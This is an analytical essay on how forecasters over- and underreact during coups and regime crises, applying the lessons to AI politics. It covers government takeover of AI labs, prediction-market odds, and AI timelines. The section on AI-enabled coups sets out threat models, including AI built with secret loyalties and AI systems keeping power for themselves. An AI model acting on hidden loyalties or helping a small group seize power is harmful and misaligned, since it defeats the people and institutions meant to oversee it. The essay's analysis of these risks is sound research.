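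This is good evidence that political forecasters overreact, but the overreaction is modest. On a question that starts at 28%, it would raise average movement from 0.20 to 0.24. Most of the tournament's questions ran for weeks or months, and hardly any concerned a revolt in progress.

For comparison, prices on a large sports-betting market moved about 5% too much, and an algorithm that forecasts baseball games moved 7% too little. In one game, a home run that tied the score raised the algorithm's estimate of the San Diego Padres' chance of winning from 26.8% to 59.6%. That jump is almost the same size as one from 28% to 58%, but it is easy to defend because the algorithm uses roughly ten years of records of how often teams in that position won. Nobody has a comparable record of what happened when rebel columns were 200 km from a capital.

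### How strong the evidence has to be

Without such a record, a forecaster has to judge how much more likely the news would be before a successful revolt than before a failed one. Multiplying the old odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio, gives the new odds. At 28% the odds of success are 0.28/0.72 = 0.389, and at 58% they are 0.58/0.42 = 1.381. A jump from 28% to 58% therefore requires news about 3.6 times as likely before a successful revolt as before a failed one.

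Whether a column advancing unopposed on a motorway is that strong a sign that a revolt will succeed depends mostly on how often failed revolts also advance unopposed. The table assumes that 90% of successful revolts do.

| Chance of an unopposed advance if the revolt will fail | Likelihood ratio | Forecast, starting from 28% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 3.6 | 58% |
| 45% | 2.0 | 44% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 37% |
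| 80% | 1.1 | 30% |

The jump to 58% is right only if three-quarters of doomed revolts would already have met resistance, which seems too many. Soldiers who are waiting to see who wins will let a column through whether or not it is going to win, and in Moscow in 1991 the losing side's tanks met little resistance. But a government with a day's warning should be able to block a motorway, so an open road becomes stronger evidence that the revolt will succeed as the hours pass. If half of doomed revolts got that far unopposed, the forecast should rise to about 41%.

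Raising the forecast on the Swift Centre's own question was easier to justify, because that question counted a two-week stalemate as a yes. A forecaster who had allowed for that and started from 46% would have reached 58% with evidence only 1.6 times as likely under a yes as under a no, and a clear road might well be evidence of that strength.

Forecasters can also count the same evidence several times. Suppose a forecaster gives a revolt a 28% chance of success, then sees four videos, each of which seems 1.4 times as likely if the revolt will succeed as if it will fail. If the videos are independent, together they are 1.4⁴ ≈ 3.8 times as likely, which raises the forecast to 60%. If all four show the same column on the same road, they are little better than one video, and the forecast should rise only to about 35%.

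### What the experiments found

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people react too much or too little to evidence. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, reports an early version of experiments with Dale Griffin that offered a way to reconcile the two views. Tversky and Griffin proposed that people respond to how striking the evidence is and pay too little attention to how much of it there is.

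In one experiment, 16 Stanford students estimated the chance that a coin favoured heads. They knew that it landed on one side three times in five when spun, but not which side. They based their estimates on the results of various numbers of spins.

| Result | Correct answer | Students' median answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 heads in 3 spins | 77% | 85% |
| 6 heads in 9 spins | 77% | 67% |
| 10 heads in 17 spins | 77% | 60% |
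| 5 heads in 5 spins | 88% | 93% |
| 19 heads in 33 spins | 88% | 60% |

In a study where students judged which way a coin was biased, only the difference between the numbers of heads and tails mattered. Three heads in a row was therefore no stronger evidence than a longer series with three more heads than tails, but the students found it much more convincing. The proportion of heads influenced them nearly six times as much as the number of spins, when the two should have counted equally. The first hours of a mutiny resemble a short run of heads because they provide a few vivid events and very little information about most of the army.

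A further experiment, with 40 students, complicates the view that forecasts swing because people overreact. Griffin and Tversky told the students in advance how likely each coin was to favour heads, then showed them the results of ten spins. When the starting chance was 10% and eight spins landed heads, the correct answer was 55%, but the median answer was 80%. When it was 33% and seven spins landed heads, the correct answer was 72%, but the students said only 57%. A forecaster who starts at 28% is closer to the second case, in which people moved too little.

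Strong starting odds also had too little influence when they favoured heads. Given a 90% starting chance and six heads out of ten, the students should have gone up to 95%, but they said 70%. Evidence that supported the starting odds had made them less confident. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) shows that this can happen to anyone who gives too little weight to their earlier beliefs, and that such a person's opinions will mostly follow the latest news. In a crisis, an analyst who forgets how rarely rulers fall will make forecasts that swing with each report.

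Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied a task closer to watching a government, although their "regimes" were urns. Participants saw a series of balls drawn from an urn of mostly red balls. The experimenters might switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue ones, and participants had to estimate the chance that this had happened. Participants knew how often switches occurred and how different the urns were, but paid too little attention to both and reacted mainly to the colours they saw.

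Suppose balls are drawn from an urn that is 60% red, with a 2% chance before each draw of a switch to an urn that is 60% blue. If the first three balls are all blue, the chance that a switch has happened is only 13%, because switches are rare and blue balls are common in both urns. But if the urns are 90% red and 90% blue and the chance of a switch is 10%, a single blue ball on the first draw raises the chance that a switch has happened to 50%. Someone who reacts similarly in both situations will overreact in the first and underreact in the second.

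In three experiments, the first with 40 participants, Massey and Wu found that overreaction was most common when change was rare and the signals were unreliable, as with rumours about a long-established dictator. Underreaction was most common when change was frequent and the signals were clear. Afghanistan in the summer of 2021 was closer to the second case, since districts were falling every day and nobody doubted who held them. However, their theory predicts only where people will overreact more, so it can't be used to tell whether a given forecast was too high.

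Practice may not stop forecasts from swinging, since coup forecasters get very little feedback. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2013) tested 12 combinations of conditions and found that people improved greatly with practice in some and hardly at all in others, depending partly on how consistent the feedback was.

The largest of these experiments is in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024). The researchers showed 500 people a card from one of two decks and asked which deck it came from, varying the mix of suits so that some cards were almost worthless as evidence and others nearly conclusive. Participants treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. They switched from overreaction to underreaction at a likelihood ratio of about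 1.8.

In this experiment, people knew which way to adjust their estimates but not how far, so they tended to adjust by a moderate amount. The average response was close to 0.88 × S^0.76, where S is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For news with a ratio of 1.5, this formula gives a perceived ratio of 1.56, so a forecast of 28% would rise to 38% instead of 37%. Overreacting to one report of that strength therefore can't explain a jump to 58%.

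A long series of weak reports might explain more. Ten independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.05, should together move a forecaster from 28% to 39%. If he overvalues each by as much as the formula implies, he will reach 49%. This calculation extrapolates far from an experiment with playing cards, and the experiment itself gives a reason to doubt it, because participants reacted less to several cards shown at once than to one card of equal total strength.

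The basic pattern has held up well outside the laboratory. When Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to update their forecasts during a hypothetical game, the fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter and underreacted to those in the fourth. Prices in betting markets covering about 260,000 sporting events, and in the market for options on US shares, moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was close. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, attribute such errors to limits on attention and information processing. But *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, a newer working paper, suggests the pattern can fail when people overlook several features of a problem at once, as they easily might in a coup.

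Even so, this theory fits the Syrian forecasts better than a general tendency to overreact does. In 2012 observers overreacted to individual defections, which were weak evidence, and in 2024 bettors at first underreacted to the loss of Aleppo, which was strong evidence. The theory also implies that forecasters watching a day-long mutiny may react too slowly to decisive news, because the outcome is so near.

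### Small steps

These experiments suggest that forecasters should update often and by small amounts. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) examined more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from all four years of the tournament. The most accurate forecasters updated this way, while the less accurate tended either to re-enter their old forecast or to make occasional large changes.

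Atanasov and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts Assad's chance of losing office at 25%, enters 25% again later, then moves to 45% and finally to 9%. Her two changes were 20 and 36 percentage points, an average of 28, which they would treat as a sign of lower skill.

People who update in small steps are more accurate partly because their first forecasts were better, so they had less to correct. A poor forecaster who copied their small steps would stay near a bad starting point. The tournament's randomly assigned training provides better evidence that the habit itself helps. In Scientific American, the researchers report that this training led to smaller, more frequent updates and better accuracy, though it also covered much else.

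Most of the questions also unfolded slowly. Moving a forecast by three percentage points a day is sensible during an election campaign, but at that pace a forecaster who gave Assad a 5% chance of losing power when Aleppo fell would have reached about 30% by the day Assad fled.

Atanasov and colleagues also note that US intelligence training stresses the danger of reacting too little, which may encourage analysts to react too much. A group can also overreact even if none of its members does. If each forecaster sees a colleague's estimate rise and treats it as new information, even though both read the same report, the group's average will rise further than the report justifies. The tournament forecasters in this study couldn't see one another's estimates, so the study can't show how large this effect is.

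### Footage, rumours and hopes

Experiments measure how people respond to evidence they are given, but in a coup, someone also decides what evidence forecasters see. The explanations below are plausible, but much less data supports them than supports the experimental findings.

Rebellion is easier to film than loyalty. Suppose five of an army's 100 units join a revolt and post videos of it, while the other 95 stay in their barracks and post nothing. An online observer sees five defections and no sign of loyalty. He could correct for this by estimating how many videos a failing revolt would produce, but that is hard to do while the videos are arriving.

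Both sides also have reasons to lie. Rebels claim that whole divisions have joined them, and governments announce that everything is under control. If rebels claim mass defections before 90% of successful revolts and 80% of failed ones, such a claim should raise the forecast probability of a revolt's success only from 28% to about 30%. Forecasters can't ignore rumours, though, because even a false one may affect the outcome if officers believe it. They have to judge both whether a rumour is true and who is likely to act on it.

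Broadcasters and editors probably prefer bold forecasts to dull ones. If 50 analysts privately give a revolt an average 30% chance of success, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the highest estimate will typically be above 60%. If a producer invites that analyst, experts will seem much more confident in the revolt than they are on average, even though no analyst has overreacted.

Analysts also risk little by exaggerating when their wording is vague, though that doesn't show how often they do it. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%.

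In an earlier version of the card experiment, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) let participants pay for extra evidence before answering. The participants bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones. Viewers following a crisis may likewise spend too much time on running commentary and too little on finding the few facts that matter, but this result is only a hint, because buying cards in an experiment is very different from watching the news.

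Wishful thinking explains only some of the forecasts. Western officials wanted Assad gone in 2011 and expected him to go. They wanted the Shah and the Afghan government to survive and were slow to see that they wouldn't. But in 2024 US officials still opposed Assad and were slow to expect his fall, and in 2026 US agencies correctly expected a hostile Iranian regime to last. In August 1991 some American journalists wrote Gorbachev off within hours, although he was popular in the West.

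Hope may therefore have influenced some forecasts, but it can't be the main cause of all the errors. The movement test is also poorly suited to detecting it, because hope may push a forecast steadily in one direction without making it move back and forth much. A better test would compare forecasts made at the same time, on the same question, by people who want different outcomes.

### The case for large swings

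If officers act on what they expect of one another, the real chance of collapse can jump within minutes. In the threshold model described earlier, one commander's decision expanded a revolt from two to nine. A forecaster who learns of such a decision should revise the forecast substantially, because a cautious revision will leave it wrong when it matters most.

When a regime is close to its tipping point, a small change in the facts justifies a large change in the forecast. In the model that Baker and colleagues use, the regime falls if its strength is 0.5 or less, assuming that rebels face equal rewards and penalties and that private information is nearly exact. An analyst who estimates the regime's strength at 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.10, should give it a 27% chance of falling. If news lowers the estimate to 0.48 and the standard deviation stays the same, the chance rises to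 58%.

Damping these changes can leave a forecast far behind events when the news keeps pointing the same way. Suppose a ruler has a 3.5% chance of falling, then loses four cities in a row. Each loss is three times as likely if he is about to fall as if he is not, even given the earlier losses. The forecast should reach 75% after the fourth loss. A forecaster who distrusts dramatic news, and so treats each loss as only √3 times as likely, will have reached 25%. Forecasters reacted slowly in much this way in Kabul in 2021 and, to a lesser extent, in Damascus in 2024, and the delay left less time to evacuate people.

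This is a strong argument against a rule of always changing forecasts slowly, but a weaker defence of the June 2023 forecasts, because it assumes that the analyst can measure the regime's strength fairly well. If his standard deviation is 0.30 instead of 0.10, the same news raises the chance of collapse from 42% to only 53%. Early in a mutiny, outsiders usually know very little about how many units will fight, so news of the same size should change their forecasts less.

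The movement test also applies to cascades, because the equality between movement and the fall in uncertainty holds for any process, however suddenly it can change. In a volatile crisis, a good forecaster will make large changes to his forecasts, but those changes will prove right about as often as his probabilities imply. If his swings nearly always reverse, he is still making a mistake.

### What records would settle the question

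Testing both views would require the same people to forecast the same outcome repeatedly during many crises, with each forecast timestamped and the crises chosen before anyone knew how they ended. The published entries from June 2023 aren't enough, because they come from different people.

Researchers could then test the forecasts in three ways. First, if forecasters at some point gave a set of revolts a 55% to 60% chance of success but only 30% of them succeeded, the peak forecasts were too high. Second, if sharp rises tended to reverse within hours, forecasters were overreacting, and if rises tended to lead to further rises, they were moving too slowly. Third, researchers could sort the news by strength before looking at the outcomes, separating speeches and open roads from captured cities and brigades that change sides. The card experiment suggests that forecasts would move too much after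 the weak news and too little after the strong news. If the large swings are correct, neither error should appear.

If every crisis resembled the hypothetical revolt whose forecast began at 28%, detecting a bias as small as the tournament's 20% excess movement with reasonable confidence would take about 110 crises, or roughly 40 years at the recent pace of coup attempts. A bias that doubled movement would probably be detectable within about ten crises.

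Thin trading produces false swings in prediction-market prices. Augenblick and Rabin show that random errors add twice their variance to the movement between each pair of forecasts. If hourly prices are typically off by 5 points, the errors add about 0.12 over a day, more than half of the 0.20 expected for a question that starts at 28%. Researchers could avoid much of this problem with a randomised experiment. During each new crisis, they could tell half of a panel of forecasters to revise their forecasts as usual and the other half to move only half as far, then compare the groups' Brier scores. If the group making smaller changes did better after weak news but worse after strong news, the right advice would depend on the strength of the news rather than the size of the swing.

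## What the record implies for forecasting political breaks over AI

Most forecasts about AI and political power concern events that have never happened. The US government has not seized a leading AI company, and nobody has taken over a state by replacing its soldiers and officials with AI. Forecasters can use base rates from coups, mutinies and company crises, but those events happened when anyone who wanted power needed many other people to cooperate.

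### Questions with a definite answer

People often predict that the government will "take over" AI or that a lab will fall apart. Such predictions are as hard to score as "Assad's days are numbered" unless they set a deadline and define their terms. The table rewrites four possible political breaks as questions that somebody could settle, with example deadlines.

| Event | Question | What would not count |
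| --- | --- | --- |
| Seizure of a company | Will US officials gain the power to appoint its chief executive or direct its research before 2029? | Buying shares, signing contracts or restricting sales |
| Emergency halt to a model | Will a government order lead a company to withdraw a released model from all US customers for at least seven days before July 2027? | An outage or a voluntary withdrawal |
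| Overthrow of a lab's leader | Will the chief executive lose the post unwillingly, and stay out for at least seven days, before 2028? | A planned retirement |
| Seizure of state power aided by AI | Before 2035, will a group take or keep national office illegally, hold it for seven days, and use AI for work that would otherwise have required soldiers or officials? | Using AI only for propaganda or planning |

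Small differences in how a forecasting question is worded can reverse its answer. The US order of June 2026 barred only foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, but the company then switched both models off for everyone. This counts as a halt if the question requires only that an order lead to a withdrawal, but not if the order itself must demand one. Sam Altman's removal in 2023 would count as an overthrow only if the seven days were measured to his formal reinstatement rather than to his earlier deal to return.

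The question about state power is the hardest to settle, because plotters would be unlikely to disclose what their AI systems had done. Forecasters would need to name a panel of judges beforehand. They could borrow the definition of a coup from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa*, whose rules counted a takeover as a coup even if the US government declined to call it one. Its 95 forecasters gave a 28% chance of a successful coup somewhere in Africa within six months. They received a Brier score of 0.52 after the coup in Madagascar succeeded.

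### Current odds of a government takeover

Several forecasting sites have questions about the US government taking control of AI companies. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers any company or project. A similar contract on Kalshi pays out only if the government takes "operational control", according to the terms listed by Octagon AI, a site that analyses prediction markets. CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* shows the odds on Manifold, a play-money site.

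| Event | Site | Chance | Date of forecast | Participation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US government takes control before 2029 | Metaculus | 20% | November 2025 | 82 forecasters |
| US government takes operational control before 2030 | Kalshi | 40% | June 2026 | 419 contracts |
| A top US lab is nationalised by 2030 | Manifold | 65% | June 2026 | 39 forecasters |

Kalshi's later deadline explains little of the gap between Metaculus's 20% and Kalshi's 40%. At a constant risk, a 20% chance from November 2025 to the end of 2028 would mean about 23% from June 2026 to the end of 2029. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began after the Metaculus forecast and could justify a higher number. But the Kalshi price is weak evidence, since its 419 contracts pay out at most $419 in total. In April the price fell from 43% to 34% and returned to 43% two days later, for no known reason.

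Manifold's odds had risen from 42% in early 2025, although the passing of time alone should have lowered them to about a third. In early June 2026, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that President Trump was open to partial government ownership of AI companies. Some sites might count buying a stake as a seizure, though it is not one. A related Manifold question resolves yes if leading news networks call an event a nationalisation, so an editor's choice of headline could decide the bet. In June 2025, traders in Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* gave "soft" nationalisation of a frontier firm outside the main list a 64% chance by 2030, and "hard" nationalisation 39%.

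A forecasting workshop produced more useful numbers because it separated the ways in which a government might lead. In IAPS's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, participants were asked to assume that a very advanced kind of AI would first appear in the United States by 2035, and they gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build it. Of those 34 points, 14 were for a consortium and 9 for a single private contractor, but only 4 were for a nationalised company and 3 for legal compulsion, so even people who expect Washington to lead mostly expect it to do so by agreement. The uncertainty around the 34% estimate was wide, from 11% to 61% on average, and subject experts gave higher numbers than forecasters did (40% against 28%).

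Odds on lab leaders also need a date. In May, Polymarket put the chance of Altman leaving OpenAI before 2027 at 23%. At a constant monthly risk, that chance would have fallen to about 3% by early December because less time remained.

Very few people have bet on whether AI will take over the work of government. In December 2025, the Manifold market *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* stood at 34%, but it had only five traders, too few for the estimate to be useful.

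### A procedure built on base rates

Forecasters have good reason to start from base rates. Most of the dramatic breaks described earlier, from Manaf Tlass's defection to the Wagner mutiny, left the ruler in place. Coup attempts by political outsiders usually fail too. At AI companies, only the 2023 revolt at OpenAI brought down those in charge, and nearly the whole staff had joined it.

First reports can also be misleading, as the defence secretary's sweeping announcement about Anthropic was. Forecasters are better at predicting the direction of events than their timing, as with the fall of Kabul and the return of Anthropic's models.

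A forecaster can turn these lessons into a routine:

1. Write down the question and its deadline.
2. Find at least two reference classes. If their rates differ widely, the starting point is uncertain.
3. Convert the rates to the time available. A 20% chance over three years is about 0.6% a month.
4. Give separate odds for the leader, the institution and the policy.
5. Name the signs that would change each forecast, and estimate how likely each sign is if the event is coming and if it isn't.
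6. Revise when a sign appears, and also when it fails to appear on time.

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 the US government orders an AI company to withdraw its newest model. Two senior researchers resign together, an anonymous official mentions a possible takeover, and the president calls the company dangerous. A forecaster wants the odds of a political break by 31 March.

She starts with a 5% chance that the chief executive will be forced out and a 2% chance that the government will take operational control. She sets the second figure at about three times the monthly risk that Metaculus's forecast implies for all US AI companies together, because this company is already fighting the government. She gives the order a 50% chance of still being in force. The closest precedent lasted 18 days, but one case is weak evidence. She then chooses a strong sign for each question.

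| Event by 31 March | Sign to watch for by day ten | Chance of the sign if the event is coming | Chance if it isn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive forced out | Most of the staff demand it | 30% | 2% |
| Government takes control | Officials with authority over staff move in | 60% | 2% |
| Order still in force | Officials agree to test a new safeguard | 15% | 60% |

She treats the first day's news as weak evidence. She estimates that the resignations are 1.3 times as likely if the chief executive will soon leave as if not, the anonymous remark is 1.5 times as likely if a takeover is coming, and the president's words are 1.2 times as likely if the order will last.

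| Event by 31 March | Start | After day one | Day ten, no sign | Day ten, with sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive forced out | 5% | 6% | 5% | 51% |
| Government takes control | 2% | 3% | 1% | 48% |
| Order still in force | 50% | 55% | 72% | 23% |

After day one, the odds of a takeover are 0.02/0.98 × 1.5 = 0.031, a probability of about 3%. If no officials have moved in by day ten, she multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.98, and the forecast falls to 1%. If they have moved in, she multiplies by 0.60/0.02 = 30, and the forecast rises to 48%.

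After ten days of alarming headlines and none of the three signs, the company and its chief executive look about as safe as they did at the start, but the order looks more likely to last. A pundit who called the company "in trouble" would have failed to distinguish between these three forecasts.

The procedure allows large jumps in the forecast, but their size depends on guesses. If officials move into 10% of the companies that stay independent, rather than 2%, the same sign raises the chance of a takeover only to 16%. Nobody has the data to choose between 2% and 10%.

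### If plotters no longer need people

Base rates for coups come from cases in which plotters and rulers depended on other people. In *AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove that dependence. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, begins his interview in episode 46 of AXRP (2025) by describing how people stage coups without AI. A general who wants to seize the capital needs officers to pass on his orders and soldiers to carry them out. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn the government, and in Moscow in 1991 many refused or stalled.

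The three researchers describe three ways in which AI could change this:

- Singular loyalty: a head of state or company chief replaces staff with AI systems that obey only him.
- Secret loyalty: someone builds hidden obedience into systems that an army or government later adopts.
- Exclusive access: a few people keep for themselves AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

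Suppose a ruler has 100 army units and falls if 50 of them refuse orders. When people command all the units, one general's defection matters because others may follow him. If obedient AI runs 60 units, the ruler survives even if all 40 human commanders defect, so a forecaster can learn almost nothing from their defections. But anyone who secretly controls the software could turn those 60 units against the ruler within minutes, with no defections beforehand.

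Plotters wait for good odds, so AI that improves their chances could also make attempts much more common, even if about half of them still succeed.

Davidson puts the likelihood of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. Spread evenly, that is 0.35% a year, though he has good reason to expect more of the risk to come once AI is more capable. The estimate is almost untestable, because if a sceptic says 1% and 30 years pass without such a coup, the evidence will favour the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1 (0.99/0.90).

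Plotters who use machines may still need people more than the argument suggests. Someone has to refuel, repair and guard the machines, and those people can refuse too. The Afghan air force flew less once its foreign maintenance contractors left. Armies would also have to deploy autonomous weapons widely before anyone could seize a country by hacking or commanding them.

AI systems might also refuse to help with a coup if their developers train them to reject illegal orders. A plotter who relies on them instead of soldiers takes a huge risk if he can't be sure they will obey, since he may have too few people left to stop them from keeping power for themselves. Some critics therefore think that if people are careless enough to allow an AI-enabled coup, they would probably lose control of AI anyway. But developers could make AI obey its owner without making it obey the law, which is what a coup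 would require.

If rival companies, the courts and the legislature all have AI as good as the plotter's, he again has to guess what others will do. Davidson and his colleagues recommend sharing access for this reason, and they also recommend checking AI systems for secret loyalties. A cynical leader could use the risk of a coup as a pretext for putting his own allies in charge of AI companies.

The argument is strong as a conditional forecast but weak on timing. People still run armies and ministries in 2026, so the old base rates remain the best starting point for a crisis next month, but they deserve less weight for later deadlines. A forecaster who sees a 5% chance that AI will have replaced most of a regime's forces by the deadline should give the base rates 95% of the weight, and one who sees a 50% chance should give them half.

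### Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow

That weight depends on how fast AI improves, and forecasts of that speed have often been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts, including some of the panel's and his own, with what happened.

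| What they forecast | Forecasters | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | Experts; superforecasters | 3.4 hours; 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
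| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

In the third row, AI almost reached the forecast for December while the panel was still answering the survey. The biggest miss was on mathematics, where the median forecast from over a thousand published AI researchers was 28 years too late. Todd was also wrong, having given the mathematics result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86.

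One unexpectedly fast trend could have caused all five failures, so they are not independent. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, though he included some that seem too high, such as his own revenue forecast of $225 billion. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP. This supports some caution about politics, because institutions may change much more slowly than test scores.

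Enthusiasts have made the opposite mistake of predicting progress too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small unofficial scorecard, had settled five predictions by August 2026, and four had come too early. Those four included the claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, AI 2027. They later raised the figure to 75%. Todd's rule of thumb is that what AI company leaders promise within six months takes six to 18 months.

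Forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress, but that doesn't mean they also expect coups too late. AI progress comes from many companies and shows up in public test scores, while coup plotters work in secret. The record on AI progress matters mainly because the old base rates for coups could become obsolete sooner than a cautious forecaster expects.

### 2027 or 2050?

Forecasters disagree widely about when that might be. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, revises its dates every few months. It moved them later during 2025, then earlier in the spring of 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI replacing a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.

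Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Unless someone deliberately slows development, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

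The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveyed in April and May, gave far later dates. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date for that agreement was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters said 2047. The experts' overall chance of agreement by 2039 is therefore only about 20% (0.8 × 0.25).

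Different definitions explain some of the gap. The panel's AI has to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and cost at most five times as much as they do, and most of the panel has to be convinced that it exists. But the two groups also disagree in substance, because Lifland and colleagues think AI might meet an even higher standard of ability, beating top experts at virtually everything, before 2028.

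The panel answered before the new evidence came out. This autumn METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the probability of that was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

Whether they overreacted depends on how reliable the estimate is. A forecaster might have been 90% sure of the August model, which gave a speed-up this large a 4% chance, and put 10% on a rival model that gave it a 40% chance. If the measurement is exact, the rival model's probability should rise to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.036), or 53%. If such a measurement would also show a large speed-up 30% of the time when there was none, that probability should rise only to 16%. METR would not have been surprised by any overall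 pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so the estimate's reliability is in serious doubt.

Lifland and colleagues tried several other methods, which mostly pointed to dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. These methods share much of the same recent evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Still, the panel's near-term forecasts have often been too slow, which makes 2050 hard to accept as a central estimate. A forecaster could reasonably expect the milestones well before the panel does without being confident that they will arrive in 2027.

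Some of this will soon be easier to judge, because the deadline for Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that prediction only a 6% chance. It would also help to know in advance what would change each side's mind. In a similar effort, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey asking eight experts and ten superforecasters to predict how AI would affect society under several hypothetical conditions.

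### Which lessons carry over

Exact questions, separate odds and timestamped forecasts are useful whether people or AI systems carry out a regime's orders. Prediction markets with few traders will remain noisy however capable AI becomes. Lessons that depend on people being able to refuse orders are less certain to apply.

OpenAI's board gave way in 2023 because the company couldn't run without its staff. A superhuman AI researcher, as Lifland and colleagues define it, would largely end a company's dependence on its human researchers. The company might still need its lawyers, engineers and salespeople, but a threat to leave by nearly all its researchers would put much less pressure on its board. If companies have such an AI in 2027, the 2023 revolt will already be a poor guide for forecasting the next one.

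Past government behaviour may be a poor guide too. Anthropic had a judge and powerful investors on its side against the Pentagon, but such allies might not protect a company once officials saw its model as a weapon.

Forecasters can learn from only one staff revolt at an AI company and two major government actions, both against Anthropic. Neither government action ended in a takeover, but if each had a 50% chance of ending in one, there would still have been a 25% chance that neither did. The absence of AI-enabled coups so far is even weaker evidence of low risk, because nobody has yet had AI that could replace an army.
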